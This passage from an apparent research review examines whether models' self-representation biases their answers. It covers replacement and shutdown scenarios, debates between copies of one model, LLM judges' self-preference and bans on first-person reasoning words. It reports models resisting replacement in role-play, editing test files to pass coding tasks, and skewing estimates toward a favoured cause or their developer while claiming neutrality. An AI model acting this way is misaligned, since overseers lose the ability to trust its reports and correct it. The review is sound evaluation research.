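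Several details favour the explanation that the models were playing an assigned role. The scores and the deployment are invented, so the model has to accept a fiction before it has anything to protect. Two of the twelve system prompts for the deployed role instruct the model to speak as the system described or in the first person, and one question is whether the company should "fight to retain it". Stating that the losing system would be shut down had little effect on two of the three models and lowered the rate of the third, which would be odd if fear of shutdown were driving the verdicts.

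Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found something similar with a different test. They gave seven models workplace dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in one of 700 dilemmas. When the prompt told them to assume human impulses, including a drive for self-preservation, they chose it in 64, so almost all the self-interested choices came from the assigned role.

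The benchmark's best evidence for a self-concept is that the rate fell in all three models when a sentence described the new model as a fine-tuned version of the old one. Migliarini and colleagues take this to mean that models resist a break in identity and accept a successor that continues them. However, a fine-tuned version of the same model is also easier to install, and the deployed system's usual objection was the cost of integration. Hao and Ho test the identity explanation more directly by training a model to identify with its weights or its family before asking it about shutdown.

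Migliarini and colleagues also ran a companion test with real benchmark results, in which each model kept its own name. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. The model no longer has to pretend to be an invented system in this test, but favoring a product line is different from wishing to continue. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the preference comes from knowledge of product families or from deliberate training.

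### A stake without an assigned part

A model can have a stake in an answer without playing a character. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for quantities that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet that sends a donation to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A second prompt swaps the two causes. The number of spots is the same either way, so any consistent difference between the estimates is bias.

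Most models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold helped the good cause. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would help the cause. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million as it reasoned, while writing that it was ignoring the bet. Qwen models tended to write openly that they were aiming to help the cause. Longer reasoning helped in the replacement test, but in the Claude example the bias entered during the reasoning, through a series of small revisions.

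The giraffe question involves the model's values but not the model itself. In another of their questions, which comes closer to the self, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, which makes them, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The prompt assigns no role, so role-playing can't explain Claude's answers, and neither can the status quo. But Claude could favour Anthropic without representing itself as Anthropic's product. To test this, someone would have to weaken that self-representation and ask the question again.

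### Threats and rewards on neutral problems

In all these cases, the stake depends on which answer the model gives. A promised tip or threatened punishment usually depends instead on whether the answer is good, so a self-interested model would benefit from getting it right. At most, such a prompt could improve reasoning by making the model try harder.

A social media post in late 2023 spread the idea of tipping a chatbot, and *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested offers from $1 to $1,000 on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including sums, sudoku and counting the zeros in a grid. Accuracy was 68.1% with a prompt stating that there was no payment and 68.6% with one promising $0.50 per correct answer. Telling the models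 that they were human participants made no difference either, with accuracy at 68.6% with or without the offer.

Each condition included 3,680 answers, so an average gain of several points would have been hard to miss. The models also had room to improve, since they solved only 25.0% of the sudokus and counted the zeros correctly 27.2% of the time. A promised reward therefore does not seem to change accuracy on neutral problems like these.

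A language model can write a longer or more careful answer, so Belotti and colleagues overstate their case when they explain that a model has no effort to adjust because each question sets off a fixed computation. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, which other models judged without seeing the prompts. A plain appeal for effort produced the better piece in 76.8% of the comparisons that had a winner. Belotti and colleagues capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, which may have left little room for extra work.

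Zhou and Ackerman also offered each model rewards based on its preferences. They ranked outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, by having the model choose between many pairs. They then told it that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if its piece won a competition. Pieces written for a highly ranked outcome beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The giraffe estimates moved when the estimate itself determined where the money went, while here the model could only secure the outcome by writing better. These rewards went to people and animals, not to the model, so the result is weak evidence about stakes for the model itself.

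Results were more mixed in older models. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put sentences offering money or threatening punishment before a wide range of tasks for five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The work improved with some combinations of model and sentence but not with others. The threat of losing money had more effect than the promise of earning it in every model except Llama. Another model scored the work on qualities such as effort, creativity and attention to detail, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers.

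The same caution applies more strongly to Samancioglu (2025), who reports in *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* improvements of up to 1,336% in formal language under threat. The study's measures include length and vocabulary but not correctness. Its "threats" include an urgent deadline and a demanding supervisor, and none is aimed at the model.

A threat also contains emotional language, which needs its own control. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences expressing the user's fear, anger or other emotions before questions from six benchmarks. Nothing was at stake for the model, and accuracy mostly stayed close to the baseline, with more variation on social questions. A threat would have to change accuracy more than this before anyone could attribute the effect to the model's stake. Incentives can also change how a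 model answers more than what it knows. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), incentives for caution made gpt-oss-20b hedge more and make fewer confident mistakes, with a modest gain in accuracy at the high reasoning setting, while incentives for competence made its answers shorter and riskier.

Ozer and Nti tested whether threats and other pressure make models cheat on coding tasks. Each task included one test that contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass every test only by cheating, for example by editing the test file. Two Claude models never cheated. Among the other three models in the main experiment, the cheating rate was 67% under a threat of shutdown and 68% under no pressure. In an exploratory analysis, telling the models that they had repeatedly failed and been criticized for it raised the rate to 86%, but the preregistered effect of pressure was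 not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If pressure does affect cheating, the threat to the model's survival doesn't seem to be the cause.

Such threats may never reach the model's self-representation. A small hackathon project, *When Personas Become Self-Relevant* (2026), suggests a possible manipulation check. It measured how far threats of shutdown, replacement or lost reputation shifted Llama 3.1 8B's activations along a direction that separates an "attached" description of the Assistant from a "detached" one. A system prompt with the detached description cut the shift from 1.533 to 0.790. The check is partly circular because the direction came from the same kind of description as the prompt. The project didn't measure reasoning, so it doesn't show whether a model that reacts less to a threat also gives better answers.

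## Hiding which answers are the model's own

Authorship is easier to control than stakes. A model may not connect a threat with itself, but a prompt can state which text the model wrote, and an experimenter can delete that statement. This resembles blind marking, in which an examiner grades papers without seeing the names. Deleting the statement removes information about authorship but does not change the model's persona, its self-concept or the internal mark on its own messages. These experiments therefore show how models use information about authorship, and are only indirect evidence about how a model would reason with a weaker self-representation.

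### Debates between copies of a model

In a multi-agent debate, several language models (the agents) answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again. After one or more rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. The debate is meant to help agents correct each other's mistakes.

*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether it matters that an agent knows which answer is its own. In the main experiment, five copies of the same model debate, and each reads one peer's answer. The standard prompt labels the agent's previous answer "your most recent opinion" and the peer's as another agent's. The anonymised prompt lists the two answers in random order as the opinions of two agents. Since the same model wrote both answers, the standard labels don't indicate which is better.

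One of the medical questions concerns a seven-month-old with persistent watery diarrhoea after a bowel infection. A Llama 3.1 8B agent correctly diagnosed a temporary shortage of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer also argued for a problem with milk sugar but then chose fructose intolerance. In the labelled debate, the agent went through the options again and reached the right answer, but then switched to its peer's answer. In the anonymised debate, it kept the right answer.

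Conformity is the probability that an agent switches to its peer's answer after a disagreement, and obstinacy is the probability that it keeps its own. The two don't have to add up to one, because the agent can also switch to a third answer. High conformity isn't necessarily a bias, since the agent may have found the peer's answer more plausible from the start.

To separate the two explanations, Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief as an amount of mass on each possible answer. The probability that the agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. Let *a* be the prior mass on the agent's own answer and *b* the prior mass on its peer's. After reading both, the agent adds a weight *w_i* to its own answer and *w_j* to its peer's, which brings the total mass to *T*. Then

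conformity = (*b* + *w_j*) / *T*

obstinacy = (*a* + *w_i*) / *T*

and subtracting the second from the first gives

conformity − obstinacy = (*b* − *a*) / *T* + (*w_j* − *w_i*) / *T*.

The first term is the belief difference, which depends on how plausible the agent found each answer. The second is the identity bias, which depends only on whose answer it was.

Suppose an agent has a prior mass of 4 on its own answer, 2 on its peer's and none on any other. If the answers are labelled and the agent gives its own a weight of 1 and its peer's a weight of 3, both end up with a mass of 5 out of 10, so conformity and obstinacy are both 0.5. Without labels, the agent gives each answer a weight of 2. The masses are then 6 and 4, so obstinacy is 0.6 and conformity is 0.4. The agent's stronger prior belief in its own answer contributes a belief difference of −0.2, and the labels contribute an identity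 bias of +0.2. These cancel, so the labelled debate shows no gap between conformity and obstinacy.

An agent that cannot tell which answer is its own has no basis for weighting the answers unequally. Choi and colleagues therefore estimate the identity bias by subtracting the gap in the anonymised debate from the gap in the labelled one. The table shows both gaps for five models. A positive gap means the agent moved to its peer's answer more often than it kept its own.

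| Model | Graduate science (GPQA) | Professional medicine (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | School arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.124 → 0.026 | 0.151 → −0.157 | 0.261 → 0.009 | 0.169 → 0.089 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.005 → −0.082 | −0.082 → −0.067 | 0.036 → −0.064 | −0.302 → −0.157 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.392 → 0.061 | 0.435 → 0.027 | 0.507 → −0.032 | 0.124 → −0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.298 → 0.036 | 0.608 → 0.024 | 0.392 → 0.081 | 0.036 → −0.054 |
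| gpt-oss-20b | 0.040 → −0.036 | 0.236 → 0.036 | 0.180 → −0.069 | 0.190 → 0.111 |

The identity bias favoured the peer in 18 of the 20 cases. The largest bias was for Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions, where the gap fell from 0.608 to 0.024.

Some of the smaller effects may be noise. With identical agents and no labels, the average gap should be zero, because nothing distinguishes the agent's own answer from its peer's. The measured gaps range from −0.157 to 0.111, and nine of the 20 estimates of identity bias are smaller than 0.157 in magnitude. These nine include both estimates that favoured the agent's own answer, so there is little evidence here that any model is biased towards its own answers. The effects in the two Qwen models are mostly much larger.

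Part of the bias may also come from the rest of the prompt. The labelled version always puts the agent's answer first and the peer's last, and it introduces the peer's answer with "Based on the following other agents' opinions" before asking for an updated response. An agent could reasonably read this as an instruction to follow the others. A cleaner test would keep the order and instructions fixed and swap only the two labels.

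### Fewer wrongful switches, similar accuracy

Choi and colleagues argue that anonymity makes debates more trustworthy. Their evidence comes from cases where exactly one of the two answers is right. For Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions, the rate at which agents abandoned a right answer fell by 64.3% under anonymity, while the rate at which they corrected a wrong one fell by only 14.9%.

These are relative changes, so their effect on accuracy depends on the starting rates. Suppose that in disagreements with a peer, agents who see the labels abandon 10 of 100 right answers and correct 80 of 100 wrong ones. Removing the labels would then let them keep about 6 more right answers but make about 12 fewer corrections. Qwen's agents probably abandoned far more than 10% of their right answers, since they adopted the peer's answer in 80% of all disagreements on these questions, so they probably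 did better on disputed questions without the labels.

Even so, the accuracy of the final vote changed little in an appendix comparison of three of the models on all four benchmarks. Deference can do little harm to a group of identical agents because, if two of them disagree and each copies the other, they swap answers and the group has as many right answers as before. The agents may also agree on most questions from the start, and one agent's switch often won't change the majority.

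Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason not to expect a gain. In their model, every answer an agent reads comes from the same distribution as its own beliefs. If that distribution favours the right answer 70% of the time, then on average 70% of the mass added during the debate goes to the right answer, and the expected accuracy stays at 70%. This holds however the answers are weighted, so it applies to labelled debates too. But the proof treats each answer as a vote and leaves out the argument that comes with it. Agents that can tell good arguments from bad ones could still gain from anonymity. The two kinds of switch fell by different amounts, which suggests that Qwen's agents could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent.

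An agent can still be persuaded by a wrong answer when the debate is anonymous. Choi and colleagues examined five science questions on which a Llama agent kept its correct answer in the labelled debate but not in the anonymised one. In four of them, the agent weighed the answers evenly and settled on the wrong one. In the fifth, it reasoned at length and never gave a final answer.

The identity bias also changed with the format of the debate. It grew in a second round, and for Qwen2.5 7B it shrank when the agent faced four disagreeing peers instead of one. Giving the agents different personas, such as a doctor and a programmer, reduced it from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions, though the labels still had a large effect.

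Telling these models that an answer was theirs mostly made them give it up more readily. This bias fits poorly with the hypothesis that a self distorts judgement by giving the model a position to defend.

### When a judge prefers its own answers

Developers often use a language model to grade the output of other models. The usual concern is that the judge will favour its own work, which is called self-preference. The simplest test gives the judge two answers to a question, one of them its own, and counts how often it picks its own.

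With an answer key, researchers can check whether a judge that often picks its own answers simply writes better ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with verifiable answers and found that stronger models picked their own answers more often, largely because those answers were better. Without an answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a judge gives its own response and subtracts a "gold" judgement that stands in for the response's actual quality.

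*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answers in 73% of comparisons on questions about long stories and articles, while its answers were better in 66% according to the answer key. Self-preference is unjustified only when the judge picks its own worse answer, and the seven-point gap is the share of those cases minus the share in which the judge rejected its own better answer.

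Even that error may have nothing to do with the self. A question the judge got wrong is probably hard for it, and it may choose a wrong answer to a hard question no matter who wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks the substitute just as often, authorship cannot explain the error.

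On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answer over a right one with an average probability of 35.5%. It picked the substitutes with almost the same probability, which left only 0.3 points for self-preference. Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answer with a probability of 65.4%, and the control left 23.3 points for self-preference. Across all the experiments, which covered 37,448 pairs, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured bias.

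A judge might also pick its own wrong answer because it still evaluates that answer as correct. A substitute with a different wrong answer wouldn't control for this, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent, though less precise. Some self-preference seems real, at least in certain models, but studies without this control have probably overstated it several-fold.

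### Hiding authorship in style and in labels

A judge may recognise its own writing without a label, so Mahbub and Feng tried to disguise it. They replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, which another model chose to preserve the meaning. The five judges then recognised their own answers less often, and picked them less often when they were wrong. The same edits had less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so the change was probably not due to a drop in quality.

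Mahbub and Feng next had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected this to reduce self-preference further, but it increased it. They attribute this to the judge picking the answer it agrees with once the style is the same. In the terms of the debate experiment, paraphrasing removes the identity bias but leaves the belief difference. This explains why self-preference persisted after the paraphrase, but not why it grew. It may have grown because the judge weakened its rival's argument when rewriting it.

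It is also uncertain how well models recognise themselves. *Style, Not Self* (2026) asked models to pick out their own solution from a pair of computer programs. Across 14 combinations of judge and opponent, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the judge's own solution was the longer one. Most judges were choosing the longer program, so models that write long programs seemed to recognise themselves, while models that write short ones scored well below chance. Apparent self-recognition may be a preference for a visible feature that the model's own work happens to have.

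*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of style by giving the judges no model-written text. Each of ten models chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and all ten then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than those of other models, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After controls for selection quality and judge strictness, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. This average excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. An analysis of all ten that let the effect vary between judges also found no significant self-preference.

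Chae and colleagues then added labels that were true half the time. Judges scored selections labeled "your own selection" 0.43 points higher than those labeled "another language model". Whether the judge had actually made the selection made almost no difference. Selections with the first label averaged 4.92 if the judge had made them and 4.91 if it hadn't. With the second label, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48.

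The effect differed between models. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own and barely changed them for work labelled as another model's, compared with its scores for unlabelled work. GPT-5.5 did the reverse, and six of the ten judges did both. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.196 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.116.

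These results come from recent models and are better evidence than the debates that an authorship label alone can distort a judgement. The distortion has no fixed direction, since an "own" label usually raised the scores here but made agents in the debates more willing to change their minds. The tasks may explain the difference, because here the model gave a rating, while in the debates it had to reconsider in light of other opinions. In both cases, the obvious remedy is to leave the label out, which works without suppressing the model's self-representation.

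### Steering a judge away from itself

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) edited the judge's activations instead. They had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5, and used the majority verdict of three other models as the standard of quality. This let them separate cases where the judge wrongly picked its own summary, rightly picked its own, or rightly picked GPT-3.5's.

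They found steering directions in two ways. The first took the difference of means between unbiased and biased verdicts. The second optimised a vector to make the model reverse its biased verdicts. They used each method with and without authorship labels in the prompt. For comparison, they fine-tuned the judge on examples of all three kinds of case. The table shows how often each method reversed the original verdict.

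| Method | Wrongly picked its own | Rightly picked its own | Rightly picked GPT-3.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, no labels | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Difference of means, labels | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, no labels | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised vector, labels | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A good correction would score high in the first column and near zero in the other two. The first-column results look good, compared with a prompt that warned the judge about the bias, which reversed none of those verdicts. But a judge that always picked GPT-3.5's summary would score 100%, 100% and 0%, and the two difference-of-means directions come close to that. They seem to have made the judge prefer GPT-3.5's summaries to its own. The optimised vector without labels reversed about half of the judge's correct verdicts of either kind. Fine-tuning corrected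 fewer mistaken verdicts but also reversed far fewer correct ones.

Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that justified and unjustified self-preference may lie along different directions. The steering may also have had little to do with the self. The activations came from verdicts for one summary or the other, so the direction could represent Llama's style or the act of choosing a particular summary. The researchers discarded verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the summaries, but they say that position bias still interfered with the results. They did not check whether the model represented the summary as its own to begin with.

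### Correcting one's own mistakes and other people's

A conversation can also indicate authorship by position, with no label at all. The blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench* depends on this cue, since the error stands either in the user's message or at the end of the model's own unfinished reply. Its size is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

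For example, one version of Llama 3.1 8B was given extra training on texts in which the writer notices and corrects errors. It then solved 55.6% of a set of arithmetic problems when the error came from the user and 36.3% when it was in the model's reply, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.363 / 0.556, or about 0.35. Before the extra training, its blind spot on the same problems was 0.97.

The comparison changes the error's position as well as its authorship. The model must write a new reply when the error is in the user's message, but would normally stop when the error is at the end of its own reply. In an example from the study, the model's reply to "1 + 1" already reads "The answer is 3", and the model ends its turn. *Self-Correction Bench* acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects of authorship and position, even though shifting the activations towards those for a user's message also increased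 correction.

Asking for a verdict in a new turn removes the model's incentive to stop. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Self-Attribution Bias* and found that models rated code as more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it. Merely stating that the model had written the code had little effect. This second finding seems to conflict with the result of Chae and colleagues. Perhaps stating authorship matters more for story elements, whose quality is partly a matter of taste, than for code, which either works or doesn't.

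Position doesn't always matter either. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) had four models decide whether to accept a fix to a draft, after a program had verified that the fix improved it. In some cases the model had written the draft earlier in the same conversation, and in others a fresh model saw it for the first time. The study found no detectable difference between the two cases.

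Models that write out long reasoning before they answer have little or no blind spot for their own errors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B did slightly better on arithmetic problems when the error was in its own reply (91.6%) than when it came from the user (88.9%). After an error in its own reply, Qwen3 32B's accuracy was 89.4% with reasoning turned on and 4.5% with it off. The weights are the same in both modes, so a model can be able to correct itself and still fail to do so.

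The errors in these tests are artificial. *Self-Correction Bench* also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected in their own work, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these mistakes. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, in which case hiding who made the mistakes could not have helped.

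## Banning first-person and self-talk words from written reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning usually do so in the first person and check their work with phrases such as "Wait, let me double-check". These models have little or no blind spot for their own errors, and the self-talk might be part of the reason. Several groups have tested this by banning the words, though mostly to make reasoning shorter and reduce compute.

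Among them, only Yu and colleagues both banned "I" and "we" and measured accuracy. They started from words that often open reflective sentences, in which the model checks or revises a step. Their list of 31 words includes the two pronouns, interjections ("hmm", "oops"), hedges ("maybe", "perhaps") and ordinary words for working through a problem ("let", "case", "test", "assume", "using"), but not "me", "my" or "our". Results from this list cannot isolate the effect of banning "I", because the ban also covers words mathematicians use to set up problems, such as "let", "case" and "assume", and lower-case "i", a common symbol for an index and for the square root of −1.

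### Gains and losses from the same list

Yu and colleagues imposed the ban either with a prompt that asked for "formal, objective language only" and listed the forbidden words, or with the decoding mask, which prevents the model from completing a banned word. They tested the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. Both are distilled models, which learned to reason by imitating text from a larger model. All the problems were neutral. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent on BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of difficult reasoning tasks), MMLU-Pro (academic multiple-choice questions), AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and GSM8K (school arithmetic).

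| Model and ban | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no ban | 28.0 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 78.6 |
| 1.5B, prompt | 33.1 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 78.2 |
| 1.5B, mask | 28.5 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 75.6 |
| 7B, no ban | 63.7 | 38.7 | 21.6 | 91.2 |
| 7B, prompt | 61.6 | 32.7 | 23.3 | 87.7 |
| 7B, mask | 66.0 | 41.5 | 23.4 | 89.5 |

Accuracy rose in eight of the 16 comparisons and fell in the other eight. On MMLU-Pro, the prompt lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 6.0 points, while the mask raised it by 2.8. Both methods used the same word list, so at least one of these changes must come from something other than the words themselves.

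The largest relative change is the 1.5B model's fall on AIME, from 15.1% to 6.7% with the prompt. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The 6.7% also seems too low given that the model scored 23.3% with two attempts at each problem. On average, two attempts can solve at most twice as many problems as one, which suggests that the first attempts were unlucky and the true fall was smaller.

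### Banning other words instead

As controls, Yu and colleagues repeated both bans with randomly chosen words and with words the models used about as often as the self-talk. Here are the results for five of the cases above.

| Case | No ban | Self-talk words | Random words | Equally frequent words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, prompt, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 33.1 | 32.4 | 32.2 |
| 1.5B, prompt, AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
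| 7B, prompt, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 32.7 | 30.9 | 31.7 |
| 7B, mask, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 39.4 |
| 7B, mask, GSM8K | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.4 |

The prompt's large effects hardly depended on which words it banned. Control prompts that banned words like "near" and "large" produced most of the gain on BIG-Bench Hard and all of the loss on AIME. The more likely cause is the long list of prohibitions, or the request for formal language if the control prompts kept it.

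The mask gives better evidence that the choice of words matters. On MMLU-Pro, the 7B model gained 2.8 points with self-talk banned, compared with 0.3 and 0.7 for the two controls. Banning self-talk gave higher accuracy than either control for both models, both methods and all four benchmarks. Yu and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to the self-talk words. However, the control lists include "total", "value", "result" and "number", which a model needs for mathematics. Banning useful words should hurt accuracy more, so part of the difference may show only that the self-talk was dispensable.

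### Checking without the words

Yu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, judge whether each response contained any real checking, such as recalculating a step or trying another method. On GSM8K problems, the mask eliminated checking from almost none of the 7B model's responses that had contained it, while the prompt eliminated it from many. The prompt also lowered accuracy more (to 87.7%, against 89.5% with the mask), as one would expect if the checking was useful rather than the words.

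In one response under the mask, the model worked around the ban. It identified a contradiction, attributed it to a mistake in "my understanding", and reread the problem. It then rejected "the initial answer given by the assistant" and gave a corrected one. Without "I", the model apparently still attributed the earlier answer to its own role, but in the third person.

The prompt often failed to remove the words, and on MMLU-Pro it sometimes made "wait" more frequent. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied this kind of failure with requests such as naming the capital of France without using the word "Paris". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used the forbidden word in 5% of cases when it would have been an unlikely answer without the ban, and in 44% when it would have been a very likely one. Distilled reasoning models use "wait" habitually, so asking them to avoid it may have little effect. The results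 with the prompt are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model reasons without self-talk.

### Shorter reasoning under a token limit

Every response in these tests had to fit within 4,096 tokens. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same two models with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. On AIME 2024, the smaller model averaged 16,416 tokens per response and got 31.7% of answers right. The larger model averaged 13,782 tokens and got 50.8% right. Both accuracies were more than double what Yu and colleagues measured without any ban. The 4,096-token limit probably cut off many solutions before the models reached an answer.

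Under such a limit, anything that shortens reasoning can raise accuracy by letting the model finish. The 1.5B model's MMLU-Pro scores fit this explanation. Most of those questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, but the model scored 7.7% without a ban and 9.4% at best. It must often have given no usable answer, and the gain of 1.7 points may only mean that it gave one more often. On GSM8K, responses averaged 677 and 1,533 tokens in the tests by Liu and colleagues, so the limit would seldom have mattered. GSM8K is also the only benchmark where both bans lowered both models' accuracy. But the limit can't explain every result, because the 1.5B model did worse under both bans on AIME, where shorter reasoning should have helped most.

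*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that the same two models were less accurate on AIME problems when their responses contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm". But a hard problem is likely to produce both more hesitation and more wrong answers, so this correlation is weak evidence that removing the self-talk would improve accuracy.

### Bans that leave the pronouns in

If banning the first person caused the gains, a ban that allowed "I" and "we" should not produce them. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested such a ban in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. They banned 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "again", and no pronouns. They used three models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. On three mathematics competitions, responses became 13%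 to 31% shorter, and changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of about two points to a gain of six.

Smaller distilled models did much worse under this ban. Those in the Qwen3 family lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend on the form of the reasoning they imitate and can't check their work properly without its cue words. The models Yu and colleagues tested were also distilled, so their results may not generalize to other reasoning models.

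However, distilled models don't always lose accuracy. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and similar words less likely in the same 1.5B model. Accuracy barely changed on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, measured how strongly a model's activations at each step were statistically related to its activations for the correct answer. The relation was usually weak but rose sharply at a few steps, often where the model wrote "So", "Hmm", "Wait" or "Therefore". Blocking these words significantly lowered accuracy in mathematics, while blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because "so" and "therefore" introduce conclusions and may be harder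 for a model to replace than "hmm". The model may also have rarely used the other tokens, in which case blocking them would make little difference whatever they meant.

Liu and colleagues tried a more selective ban. They noticed that models often stop to confirm a step that was already correct, which they call self-affirmation. "Self" here refers only to the model's earlier text. Models tend to give "wait" a fairly low probability at these points, so the researchers blocked the word only when its probability was below a threshold. With a threshold chosen for each of five models, responses became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter, and average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks stayed within 0.7 points of the original. Raising the threshold also removed some useful checks, and the 7B model's average accuracy fell from 82.0% at a threshold of 0.7 to 80.2% at 0.9.

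These studies suggest that much of the visible self-checking is unnecessary but some is useful. All of them left first-person pronouns in, so neither conclusion depends on the pronouns.

### Does any gain need a self?

Two further experiments show how much accuracy can change when a researcher interferes with words that have nothing to do with the model. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, suppressed a single word in the question and left the model free to reason as it liked. Their method has four steps:

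1. The model answers the question normally.
2. The researchers delete each word of the prompt in turn and measure how much this changes the probability of that answer.
3. Starting with the most influential word, they ask the model whether its answer depends on the word, and stop at the first one it judges irrelevant.
4. After the model has read the prompt again, they set the stored vectors for that word to zero, and the model writes a new answer. The word contributes nothing directly to this answer, although the vectors for later words in the prompt may still carry information about it.

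The smallest of the four models, Qwen-3.5-4B, gained 3.9 points on average over five benchmarks, from 67.5% to 71.4%. The larger models gained between 1.1 and 1.5 points. On GSM8K the smallest model rose from 72.3% to 81.2%, compared with 73.5% when the researchers suppressed a randomly chosen candidate word. The suppressed words were mostly connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations. A pronoun in a school arithmetic problem usually refers to a character in the problem, so there is no reason to think the method weakened the model's self-representation. Yet the method's largest gain was bigger than any single-attempt gain from banning self-talk.

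In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) found phrases in each model's reasoning that were associated with high confidence, then prompted the model to avoid the top five. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 62.0% to 25.1% in a distilled Llama model and rose from 27.4% to 50.1% in Qwen 2.5. For comparison, they also told each model to use its five phrases. In seven of the nine models, both instructions moved accuracy in the same direction, whereas they should have had opposite effects if the phrases themselves mattered. Most of the change seems to come from adding any instruction about wording, which could also be true of the prompt that banned self-talk.

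In the experiments with accuracy scores, shorter reasoning, the disruption caused by the prompt and the removal of dispensable words are therefore enough to explain any gains, so there is no reason to attribute them to weaker self-representation. Banning "I" could still have a real effect, but these results can't isolate it because no experiment banned the word separately.

Some evidence suggests that the "I" in written reasoning is largely a habit of phrasing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined an activation pattern that accompanies phrases such as "I need to" and "I should". The pattern was also strong for "First, I should consider the activity of the wild yeast", which the study classes as containing no reasoning. This is only one pattern, and others may connect the pronoun to something deeper than phrasing.

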